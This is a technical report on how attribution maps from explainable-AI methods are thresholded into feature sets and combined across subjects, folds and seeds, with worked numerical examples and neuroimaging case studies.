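# Feature Sets Selected from Attribution Maps: Stability and Validation

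## What is an attribution map, and why reduce it to a set of features?

An attribution map scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Such maps are among the most common tools of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. The map usually appears as a heatmap over a photograph, highlighted words in a text, or a ranking of genes in a patient's genetic profile. Researchers often keep only the highest scores, check which features recur across many inputs or trained models, and publish those features as the ones the model uses, or as candidate biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease).

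In this report, a model is a function f that takes an input x of d numbers and returns a single number f(x), the output score. Each element of the input is an input feature, such as a pixel, a word, a gene, or a connection between two brain regions. A model that sorts inputs into classes computes one output score per class, and each attribution map explains one of those scores, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" can differ on the same photograph. An attribution method produces the map by giving each input feature an attribution score. Many methods give signed scores, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it, while others keep only the magnitude.

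### The main attribution methods

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes with feature i. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a feature's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels and called the result a saliency map. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass.

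The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model receives no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

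IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1. This illustrates completeness, which means that the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features still depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the product f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature one half when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives everything to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0). Both maps are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline.

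Class activation maps work at a coarser level. Convolutional networks, a common design for image models, apply many small filters to an image, and each filter k produces a grid Aᵏ of the places where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, weights the grids of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient and adds them up:

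map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. In the networks described, the map is a 14 × 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. A Grad-CAM map can therefore indicate a region, but it gives little information about individual pixels.

Occlusion does not use gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. The score of a patch is f(x) minus the output for the same image with the patch replaced by a neutral value. However, an image with a grey square in it may resemble nothing in the training data, and part of the drop in output may be due to that mismatch.

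*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which also removes parts of the input, but removes many at once, chosen at random. LIME records the model's output for thousands of these variants, then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. For images, the parts are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Because the variants are random, two runs on the same input can give different scores.

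SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it, one starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the features one at a time. Each revelation shifts the expected output, and a feature's score is its average shift over all possible orders:

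φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all groups of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Exact calculation takes on the order of 2ᵈ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features, so software approximates the scores for most models. The user must also choose whether to fill in the unknown features with values drawn from the data regardless of the known ones, or only with values that are plausible alongside them. The two choices are equivalent only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

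Methods with the same completeness property can still divide credit differently among features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ sets the minimum. The Shapley rule assigns half to each feature, because the output changes only after both have moved from the baseline. Selecting the top feature therefore gives x₁ under integrated gradients and a tie under the Shapley rule, even though noise and sample size play no part in this example.

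### One input or many

All of these methods explain a single prediction, so describing the model as a whole requires a summary of many maps. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that are important globally may be unimportant for a given input, and vice versa. For their text classifiers, they scored each word's global importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all documents. Without absolute values, a feature that counts strongly for a class in half of the inputs and strongly against it in the other half would have an average weight near zero.

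A summary also relies on each feature meaning the same thing in every input. This holds reasonably well for words and genes, but the pixel in row 100, column 100 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Neuroimaging studies therefore align every scan to a common reference brain, so a given voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) falls in roughly the same anatomical location for each patient. This is one reason averaged and counted maps are more common for brain scans than for everyday photographs.

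### Why people want a set

The most immediate reason to reduce an attribution map to a set of features is brevity. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. They therefore limited LIME's explanations to at most K words or image patches. K was usually 10 in their experiments, and 6 in one of them.

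In medicine and biology, the selected feature set is often the end product. A brain scan contains millions of voxels, but a clinician can compare a list of a few regions with the literature, or a laboratory can follow it up. Researchers here want to understand the disease, and they use the model to find candidate features.

Developers also use a short list of features to look for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the available data but fail elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of its most important words was "Posting", which is part of the header text. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on a new collection of websites about the two subjects.

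Finally, a set can define a smaller input for a new model. A test that measures twenty genes is cheaper than one that measures twenty thousand, and removing misleading features may also improve the model. In a follow-up experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers the top words for ten posts at a time and let them delete any that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, which removed about 200 words on average, the classifiers did better on the websites, which the workers had never seen. But the workers chose which words to remove, and the scores were used only to pick which words to show them. Selecting features by high scores alone is less reliable. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that the axioms behind Shapley scores do not guarantee a good subset for prediction.

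Researchers have thresholded saliency maps since they were introduced. Simonyan and colleagues used the top 5% of pixels as a starting point for outlining the object in a photograph, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum to draw a box around the object. Both groups were trying to locate an object and could check the result against boxes with known positions. Locating an object is a different task from identifying what the model relied on. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the pixels of the leaf beneath a cabbage butterfly also received credit. Those pixels count as an error when judged against a box around the butterfly, but they may well have contributed to the prediction.

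### From a trained model to a reported set

Studies that report a set of features generally follow the same sequence, although the details vary considerably:

1. Train a model, or several, to predict a label from the input features.
2. Compute an attribution map for each input of interest, often restricted to inputs outside the training data.
3. Cut each map with a selection rule, such as "keep the top 5%", to obtain a selected set.
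4. Count how often each feature is in the selected set across inputs, subjects or training runs (its selection frequency), and keep those above a second threshold.
5. Report the survivors, usually with an interpretation drawn from the literature on the subject.

*Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* (Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows both the sequence and a frequent departure from it. The study used 2,694 magnetic resonance scans from four cohorts. One of its models distinguished Alzheimer's disease, the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia and normal cognition with a balanced accuracy (in effect, the average accuracy over classes) of 78%. The team applied integrated gradients to the test scans this model had classified correctly, using the average scan of cognitively normal people as the baseline. They then averaged the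 maps for each disease, smoothed and thresholded the result, and reported the hippocampus for Alzheimer's disease and the insula and frontal lobe for frontotemporal dementia.

This version averages the scores across patients and then makes the cut, with no counting step. A region with an enormous score in a few patients can therefore be selected, whereas a count would show that most patients don't have a high score there. Because the maps come only from correct classifications, they also don't explain the model's errors.

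*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) runs a randomized method such as LIME or SHAP many times on one input, turns each run's scores into a set of features, and then records the share of runs that reproduce a reference set exactly. The model and the input stay fixed, so the sets vary only because of the method's own randomness. Counting over patients or retrained models would measure something else, even under the same name.

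### Three claims behind one list

A published set of features can carry up to three claims, and authors do not always specify which of them they intend.

One claim about a selected feature set is that the procedure keeps returning it. The calculation by Conti and colleagues addresses this claim directly when the reference set comes from the method's own average scores. They prove that the evidence in favour of that set grows without limit as the variation between runs shrinks towards zero. This result concerns only repeatability, so a procedure that returned the same ten pixels for every model and every image would score perfectly.

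Another claim is that the model depends on the features, meaning that its output would change if they changed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created a clear case by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 of 27 graduate students named snow as a possible feature, up from 12 beforehand. The attribution maps helped students suspect that the classifier used snow, but the pattern of predictions on new photographs is firmer evidence that it did.

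The remaining claim is that the features matter in the world, regardless of how any model uses them. Clinicians knew that shrinkage of the hippocampus is a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease long before anyone trained a network on scans. A map that highlights the hippocampus is therefore encouraging, but it adds little to the medical case and does not establish that the network needs the region. Gryshchuk and colleagues call for further experiments on what their maps mean. They also tried other attribution methods on their models and got diffuse, unspecific maps, so the match with the literature depends on one method out of several.

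Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. The wolf classifier depended on snow, which has no bearing on whether an animal is a wolf. Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the expression levels of two genes rise and fall together, but only one of the genes causes a disease. A model can predict the disease equally well from the other gene, and an attribution method may then select that gene in every patient. Changing that gene's value in the input would change the model's output, so the claim of dependence would be true, but a drug targeting the gene would not treat the disease. Retraining the model from a different random start might make it rely on the causal gene instead, which would change the list of selected genes with no change in the disease.

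## How is one map cut into a set of features?

Selection rules differ in what they hold fixed, such as the number of features or their share of the total attribution score. Two researchers using different rules can therefore report different sets from the same map without either making a mistake.

### The selection rules

Consider a map of eight features with positive scores that add up to 1:

0.30, 0.22, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02

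In the formulas, aᵢ is the score of feature i, d is the number of features, and a₍₁₎, a₍₂₎ and so on are the scores sorted from highest to lowest.

| Rule | Keeps feature i if | Setting | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k | aᵢ is one of the k highest scores | k = 3 | 3 |
| Top percentage p | aᵢ is one of the p × d highest scores | p = 25% | 2 |
| Fraction c of the maximum | aᵢ ≥ c × a₍₁₎ | c = 0.5, so the cut is 0.15 | 3 |
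| Mean plus z standard deviations | aᵢ ≥ m + z × s | z = 1, so the cut is 0.215 | 2 |
| Share τ of the total | i is among the top k\*, the smallest k for which a₍₁₎ + … + a₍ₖ₎ ≥ τ × total | τ = 75% | 4 |
| Otsu's threshold | aᵢ > t, for the t that maximises w₁w₀(m₁ − m₀)² | none | 3 |

Top k and top percentage use only the order of the scores, while the share rule also uses their sizes. Here the running totals are 0.30, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.80, so the fourth feature takes the sum past 75%. Conti and colleagues call this rule adaptive because the number of features can differ from one map to the next. The number can also differ between runs of a randomized method on the same input, especially if a running total is close to τ. With τ at 80%, any drop in the combined score of the top four features would add a fifth.

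For the standard deviation rule, m is the mean score (0.125) and s is the standard deviation (0.090). At z = 2 the cut is 0.306, which is above every score, so the set is empty. On a map this small, the formula for the standard deviation also affects the result. Dividing by d − 1 instead of d raises the cut at z = 1 to 0.222, which leaves only the top feature.

Otsu's method comes from image processing, where it separates an object from its background. It tries every possible cut t and picks the one that puts the two groups of features furthest apart, allowing for their sizes. Here w₁ and w₀ are the shares of features above and below the cut, and m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the two groups. Researchers have used the method to turn heat maps of chest X-rays into outlines of suspected disease. It is useful because nobody has to pick a number, but the result can still be fragile. In the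 example, the quantity it maximises is 0.00620 for three features and 0.00608 for two, so a small change in one score could alter the set.

Otsu's method also assumes two groups, but a map may have more. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026), which outlines skin lesions from score maps, describes a variant that first looks for three groups, separated by thresholds θ₁ and θ₂. If (θ₂ − θ₁)/σ, the gap between the thresholds in units of the map's standard deviation, is large enough, the variant keeps only the top group. Otherwise it uses the ordinary two-group cut. Splitting the eight scores into three groups would put 0.30 and 0.22 in the top group, so the variant would keep two or three features, depending on the minimum gap required.

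Other rules compare each feature's importance with an equal share, which is the importance it would have if all features mattered equally. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) sets the cut 20% above that share. In the example, the equal share is 0.125 and the cut is 0.15, which happens to be half of the maximum for these scores.

The rules differ most on maps that are very flat or very peaked. If all eight scores were 0.125, the half-of-maximum rule would keep every feature and the 75% share rule would keep six, while the top 25% rule would keep two, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. If one feature scored 0.93 and the others 0.01 each, the first two rules would keep only that feature, and the top 25% rule would add one of the negligible ones. The top 25% rule also returns a set from a map of pure noise, so getting a set does not show that the map contains anything worth selecting.

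### Choices before the cut

Most published sets also depend on how the scores were processed before the rule was applied, including how negative scores were treated. Suppose the second score in the example were −0.22. Ranking by signed score would select 0.30 and 0.16, which are both evidence for the class. The two largest scores in absolute value would be 0.30 and −0.22, so that set would mix evidence for the class with evidence against it. Either set can be useful, but readers can't tell which kind they have from the feature names alone.

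Dolci, Cruciani and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Generative Multimodal Neuroimaging-Genomics Framework for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease*, used different sign rules within a single model that combined brain scans, 1,378 connections between brain networks and 565 gene variants. For scans and connections, they kept scores with large absolute values, whether positive or negative. For gene variants, the scores also had to be positive. Because the inputs differed so much in size, the team set the cutoff at the 99.5th percentile for scans, the 98th for connections and the 65th for gene variants. For one full map of each kind, these cutoffs would leave about 10,600 voxels, 28 connections and 198 variants, before removing variants with negative scores. Selection was therefore much less strict for gene variants, which had to score in the top 35%, than for voxels, which had to score in the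 top 0.5%.

The number of features a percentage cutoff keeps also depends on what counts as a feature. Brain scans include many empty voxels around the head, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives each of them a score of exactly zero. Adding eight such zeros to the example would double the number of features, so a top 25% cutoff would keep four instead of two, even though the original eight are unchanged.

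Normalisation puts maps on a common scale, and researchers can apply it to each map separately or to the whole dataset. If a second patient's scores were one tenth of those in the example, dividing each map by its own maximum would give both patients the same set. A single cut-off of 0.15 for the whole dataset would select three features for the first patient and none for the second. Scaling per map lets every patient contribute features, including those whose maps contain hardly any evidence. A common cut-off preserves the difference in strength, but a few patients with large scores may then supply most of the selected features.

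Dividing by the maximum also lets one extreme pixel set the scale for the whole map. If the top score in the example doubled to 0.60, half of the maximum would be 0.30, and the second and third features would drop out even though their own scores had not changed. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, instead divided each map by its 99th percentile, which is much less sensitive to a single voxel. Rules that use only the order of the scores, such as top k, select the same features however the map is rescaled.

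### From pixels to regions

Researchers often pool pixels or voxels into regions, since anatomists have names for regions and single voxels are noisy. Suppose the eight scores belong to three regions of different sizes:

| Region | Scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Share of scores above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 of 1 |
| B | 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.105 | 0.16 | 1 of 4 |
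| C | 0.22, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.093 | 0.22 | 1 of 3 |

Region B ranks first by sum, second by mean, and last by the other two measures. Ranking by sum favours large regions because every extra voxel adds to the total, while ranking by mean favours small ones, partly because a few high voxels can raise their average and partly because an average over few voxels varies more by chance.

It is well known in brain imaging that summing attribution scores over regions favours large regions. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, studied a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the network's output score backwards, dividing it up at each layer until it reaches the voxels. The summed score of a region correlated strongly with its size, so the team also used the mean and the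 "gain", which divides a region's value by its value in the average healthy person. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) also uses the mean, on the grounds that a little relevance spread over a large area may only be noise.

*The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) argues the opposite, that using the sum keeps region size from influencing the scores. However, its analysis correlated each region's relevance with that region's thickness or volume in 1,855 people, and did not choose between large and small regions. For that choice, Böhle and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a region with twice as many voxels and the same average score has twice the sum. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (2024) leaves open which measure is right and plots means,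 sums and maxima.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If a region contains scores of 0.2 and −0.2, averaging first gives zero, while taking absolute values first gives 0.2. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* (2019) averages within each region and then ranks the regions by absolute value. Its top 30 regions therefore include strongly negative ones, but a region whose voxel scores cancel out would be excluded.

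Another approach removes the effect of region size while computing the scores. *APOEFormer* (2026), which predicts from scans whether a person carries a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, masks a patch of fixed size at 100 random positions in each region and averages the change in the prediction. Each test therefore hides no more tissue in a large region than in a small one. However, the score may understate a region whose signal is spread out, because a small patch hides little of that signal.

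### Cutting a ranking or searching for a set

All of the selection rules above rank features by a single score, fixed before the selection. The resulting sets are therefore nested. As k grows, the set only gains features, so the top six always include the top four.

The most useful set of a given size need not behave this way. For example, a model might output max(0.6x₁, x₂x₃), where each x is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if hidden. The best single feature is x₁, which gives 0.6. The best pair is x₂ and x₃, which gives 1 and leaves x₁ out. Either x₂ or x₃ alone gives 0, so a procedure that scored features one at a time would miss both.

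*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such sets directly. Its method, TRACE, divides an image into about 64 regions. It draws 32 random masks that each keep exactly k regions and replace the rest of the image with a baseline, then records the model's response to each. It picks the seven masks with the strongest response and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. After five rounds, it returns the best of the masks it has tested, which number at most 160. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight regions from 64.

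The team compared masks of different sizes on 100 images that the vision model CLIP had classified correctly. They ranked the regions within each six-region mask and compared the top four with the mask TRACE found when it looked for four regions from the start. On average, the two sets shared 43% of their regions. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of regions in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 0.30, whereas nested sets would have scored 1. The top four regions of a sixteen-region mask scored 0.19.

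Part of this disagreement may come from the search. TRACE samples at random and does not guarantee the best mask, so two searches for four regions might also disagree. Repeating the search at the same size with different random starts would show how much of the gap is due to size. The 43% overlap is also far above the about 6% expected from two random sets of four. Even so, a four-region mask from such a search can't be assumed to be the core of the six-region mask.

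The masks were also close to interchangeable by one measure. Gu and colleagues extended each mask to a full ranking of the regions, then revealed the regions in that order and averaged the model's response along the way. The averages were 0.868 starting from four regions, 0.870 from six and 0.872 from eight. A step-by-step ranking without a starting mask reached 0.839, and random starting masks reached about 0.826. Searching for combinations therefore raised the average, but by about the same amount for different combinations, so it is hard to call any of them the one set the model uses.

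### How many features to keep

One way to justify k is to check how much of the total attribution the top k features hold:

C(k) = (|a₍₁₎| + … + |a₍ₖ₎|) / (|a₁| + … + |a_d|), with the scores in the numerator sorted by absolute size

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used this check to justify how many features they switched off in a study of demographic bias in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a layer's activity into many components, few of which are active at once. The researchers switched off the top 100 features in each layer. In most layers, 100 features held 75–85% of the total absolute attribution, and going to 200 typically added only 5 to 10 percentage points.

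The justification failed in the first layer, where 100 features held only about 30% of the attribution, although the same k covered most of it in another layer. The first layer's curve was much flatter, which suggests that many features had small scores. A fixed share, such as 75%, would have avoided the mismatch but made the first layer's list far longer. Neither choice tests whether the scores are right, because C(k) is a share of the attribution method's own total. A method that concentrated its scores on a few irrelevant features would still produce a high C(k).

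Other studies choose the cut that best serves a particular purpose. *ADAG* (2026) highlights high-scoring words in example texts, and a language model uses them to describe what a group of internal features does. It compares two rules, each with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One cuts at the k-th highest score in the whole dataset, and the other cuts at the highest percentile that still highlights at least k different pieces of text. The percentile rule with k = 1 gave the best descriptions. Siegel and colleagues tried several percentiles on tasks with a known answer, and the best was the 99th for brain scans but the 95th for photographs. A percentile chosen for one kind of data may therefore be a poor choice for another, and a percentile tuned to a known answer needs testing on examples not used for tuning.

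### Reporting a sweep of thresholds

No single cut is clearly right, so a study should show how its results change at other cuts. *IMEX* describes its 20% margin as adjustable but leaves the effect of changing it to future work. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a better example in *Explainable Deep Learning for MRI-Negative Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*. They combined the maps of patients with epilepsy into one group map, scaled it from 0 to 1, and cut it at every threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05, with finer steps between 0.500 and 0.600. At each threshold, they scored 111 brain regions by the share of their voxels above it. They compared neighbouring thresholds by the rank correlation of the region scores and the overlap of the top 10 and top 20 regions.

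When one map is cut at different thresholds, comparing regions is more informative than comparing voxels. Raising the threshold can only remove voxels, so the sets are nested and their Jaccard similarity is the smaller size divided by the larger. For example, nested sets of three and four features have a similarity of 0.75, whatever the scores. Region rankings, however, can change with the threshold. In the three-region example, one third of C's scores are above a cut of 0.15, compared with one quarter of B's, so C ranks above B. At a cut of 0.10, half of B's scores pass and B ranks above C.

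A useful report of a threshold sweep gives the range and steps, the number of features kept at each threshold, and the names of those that enter or drop out. It also identifies the threshold used for the main result and states whether the researchers chose it before seeing the selected features. Neighbouring thresholds usually select similar features, so the comparison should include distant ones as well. If a region is selected only within a narrow band of thresholds, the report should give that band next to the region's name.

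## How are the sets from many samples or subjects combined?

Cutting maps one at a time produces one selected set per map, and a study may have hundreds of maps. The usual way to combine the sets is to count. If M maps give the sets S₁, …, S_M, the selection frequency of feature i is

πᵢ = (number of sets that contain i) / M

The consensus set contains every feature with πᵢ ≥ θ. It therefore depends on two thresholds, one applied within each map and the other, θ, applied across maps, and a study needs to report both.

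When every map contributes exactly k of d features, the selection frequencies of all features add up to k. The average frequency is then k/d, which is 20% for a "top 20%" rule even if the maps are pure noise. Each member of the consensus set has a frequency of at least θ, so the set can have at most k/θ members. With θ = 50%, it can be up to twice as large as the set from a single map.

### Counting or averaging

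The main alternative is to average the maps and cut the average once, as Gryshchuk and colleagues did for each type of dementia. Suppose ten subjects have the following scores for four features, and the selection rule keeps the top two features in each map:

| Feature | Subject 1 | Each of subjects 2–4 | Each of subjects 5–10 | Mean | Median | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 10% |
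| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 60% |
| D | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 30% |

The top two features by mean are A and D, while a count with θ = 50% selects B and C. A has the highest mean because of a single subject. Dividing each map by its own maximum before averaging would make B and C the top two, so the two methods disagree largely because the maps have different scales.

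Counting gives each subject one vote per feature, regardless of the size of the score. D is therefore excluded because it misses the 50% threshold, even though it has by far the highest score in three subjects. If those three subjects have a distinct form of a disease, D may be the most useful finding in the data. The frequency of C can also be misleading. Its score is 0.4 in every subject, but it is selected in only six because A or D takes its place in the other four.

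Overall rankings miss such subgroups in practice too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Complete Surgical Cytoreduction* used SHAP to explain predictions of whether surgeons could remove all visible tumour in advanced ovarian cancer. The blood marker CA-125 was not among the six most important features when absolute SHAP scores were summed over all patients. In several patients, however, a high CA-125 value was a sign that complete removal was not possible.

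The maps can also come from different moments rather than different people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporally-resolved deep learning reveals autism symptom-specific neural signatures during naturalistic social experiences*, scanned children watching a short film and listed the top 5% of brain regions for each of six events. In the autistic group, the left inferior frontal gyrus was listed for five of the six events. Two frontal regions were listed only during the first three events, and a parietal region was listed for all of the last three. A count over the whole film would hide this change, so it is useful to report frequencies by subgroup or period as well as overall.

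Averages and counts can disagree sharply on real data. *Interpretable Multiscale Directed Temporal Graph Learning for MEG-Based Identification and Lateralization* used a network to classify magnetic recordings of brain activity from 43 people, some with temporal lobe epilepsy. It used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the subjects into five groups and trains five models, each tested on a different group. It ranked 26 brain regions by the weights the network computes to combine its inputs, rather than by gradients. In the lowest frequency band, four of the five regions with the highest average weight over all 43 people were not in the top five of any fold, and the other was in the top five of only one.

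A region that comes sixth in every fold can have a higher overall average than one that comes first in one fold and near the bottom in the others. The averages of the first- and fifth-place regions also differed by only 0.0006, while the standard deviation between people was about 0.037. The study therefore does not call these regions stable markers of epilepsy.

Other studies treat a high average as evidence of consistency. *Integrating multi-atlas neuroimaging data for robust biomarker identification in neuropsychiatric disorders* picks the ten regions with the highest average attention weight over all training subjects, to find features that are consistent across subjects. In the example above, feature A has the highest average but matters in only one subject out of ten. Showing consistency requires the frequencies, or at least the spread of the scores.

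### Mixed signs and absent features

As with regions, an average over maps depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) gives both versions, where Aₘᵢ is the score of feature i in map m:

average first: |(1/M) Σₘ Aₘᵢ|  absolute values first: (1/M) Σₘ |Aₘᵢ|

Opposite signs cancel in the first version, but not in the second or in a count based on absolute values. In such a count, a feature that favours the diagnosis in half of the subjects and opposes it in the other half can reach a frequency of 100%. Dolci and colleagues found many of the same brain networks among the top connections in patients with Alzheimer's disease and in healthy people, but with opposite signs. Reporting separate frequencies for positive and negative selections would preserve that difference.

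In text and categorical data, many features are missing from most inputs. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives an absent category a score of zero (*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, 2018). A word that occurs in 50 of 1,000 documents therefore has a selection frequency of at most 5%, even if the rule selects it every time it occurs. If scores are summed instead, a common word such as "the" can collect enough small, noisy scores to rank highly although it is irrelevant to the model (*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, 2023). Dividing the number of times a word is selected by the number of documents that contain it avoids both problems, but the result is unreliable for words that occur only a few times.

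### What a frequency counts

A selection frequency of 90% can mean quite different things, depending on what the researcher counted:

| Unit | What differs between maps | What a high frequency means |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one subject | The moment or the recording | The feature scores highly throughout that person's data |
| Subjects, with one model | The person | This model gives the feature a high score for most people |
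| Folds | Part of the training data, and often the test subjects | The selection survives a partial change of training data |
| Seeds (numbers that fix the random elements of training) | The starting weights and the order of the training examples | The selection does not depend on one lucky training run |
| Architectures | The design of the model | The selection does not depend on one design |

Samples from the same person should together count as one subject. The epilepsy study split each recording into ten groups of time slices, then averaged the weights within each person before comparing people. Without that averaging, the comparison would have treated 43 people as 430 subjects.

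In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three quarters of their training subjects, so agreement between folds probably overstates the agreement between models trained on separate cohorts.

Scores can vary considerably even between models that share all of their training data and differ only in their seed. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* compared ten independently trained models that predict from gene variants. Across the attribution methods tested, the median variant had a standard deviation of about 38–46% of its mean score. Despite that much variation, a variant far above the cut could stay in the selected set, but one close to the cut would be selected in some models and not in others. Two correlated features can also split the votes, so that neither reaches θ.

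Agreement between seeds cannot rule out an error that all the models share. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between a trained model and the best possible predictor into three parts: the limits of the model's design, the finite training data, and the randomness of training. Changing the seed varies only the third part. If all the patients in a dataset came from one hospital and all the healthy people from another, the models from every seed might select traces of the hospital's scanner, and those traces would have a selection frequency of 100%.

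Paillard and colleagues prove a related result for importance scores based on prediction error. Averaging the scores of many models can reduce random noise, but it does not remove the average error of the individual models. They recommend averaging the models' predictions and explaining the combined model, which usually predicts better. Integrated gradients is linear in the model, so averaging the maps gives the same result as explaining the combined model if the input, baseline and explained output are the same. This equivalence does not hold for sets combined by counting, so a consensus set need not match the top features of any model, including the combined one.

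*A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compared four networks with different architectures, all trained to detect autism from brain scans. The highlighted regions largely overlapped, and all four maps included the ventricles and the temporal cortex, but the relative importance of the regions differed. Agreement between architectures is harder to achieve than agreement between seeds, but the networks could still be relying on the same shortcut in the data.

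### Three published pipelines

Supekar, de los Angeles and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization*, trained a network to distinguish autistic females from autistic males using brain activity in 246 regions. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train five models by five-fold cross-validation on 678 people. The average accuracy was 86%.
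2. Apply integrated gradients to score every region at every time point.
3. Take the median score over the five folds.
4. Keep the top 5% of the medians over all regions and time points.

The folds are not counted explicitly, but taking the median has a similar effect. The median of five scores exceeds a threshold t exactly when at least three of the scores do. Thresholding the median map at t therefore selects the same features as thresholding each fold's map at t and keeping the features that pass in at least 60% of folds. An advantage over the mean is that one extreme fold cannot bring a feature into the set by itself. The published map does not show whether a feature passed in three folds or in all five.

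The team repeated the procedure on 95 people from an independent cohort, using the original five models without further training, and found the same areas, including the primary motor cortex and parts of the temporal lobe. This shows that those models give similar maps for new people, but not whether models trained on the new cohort would select the same areas.

Dolci and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the test subjects using the best model from cross-validation. They thresholded the brain-scan maps at the 99.5th percentile, averaged the scores in each of 55 regions, and kept the regions that passed in at least 99% of subjects.

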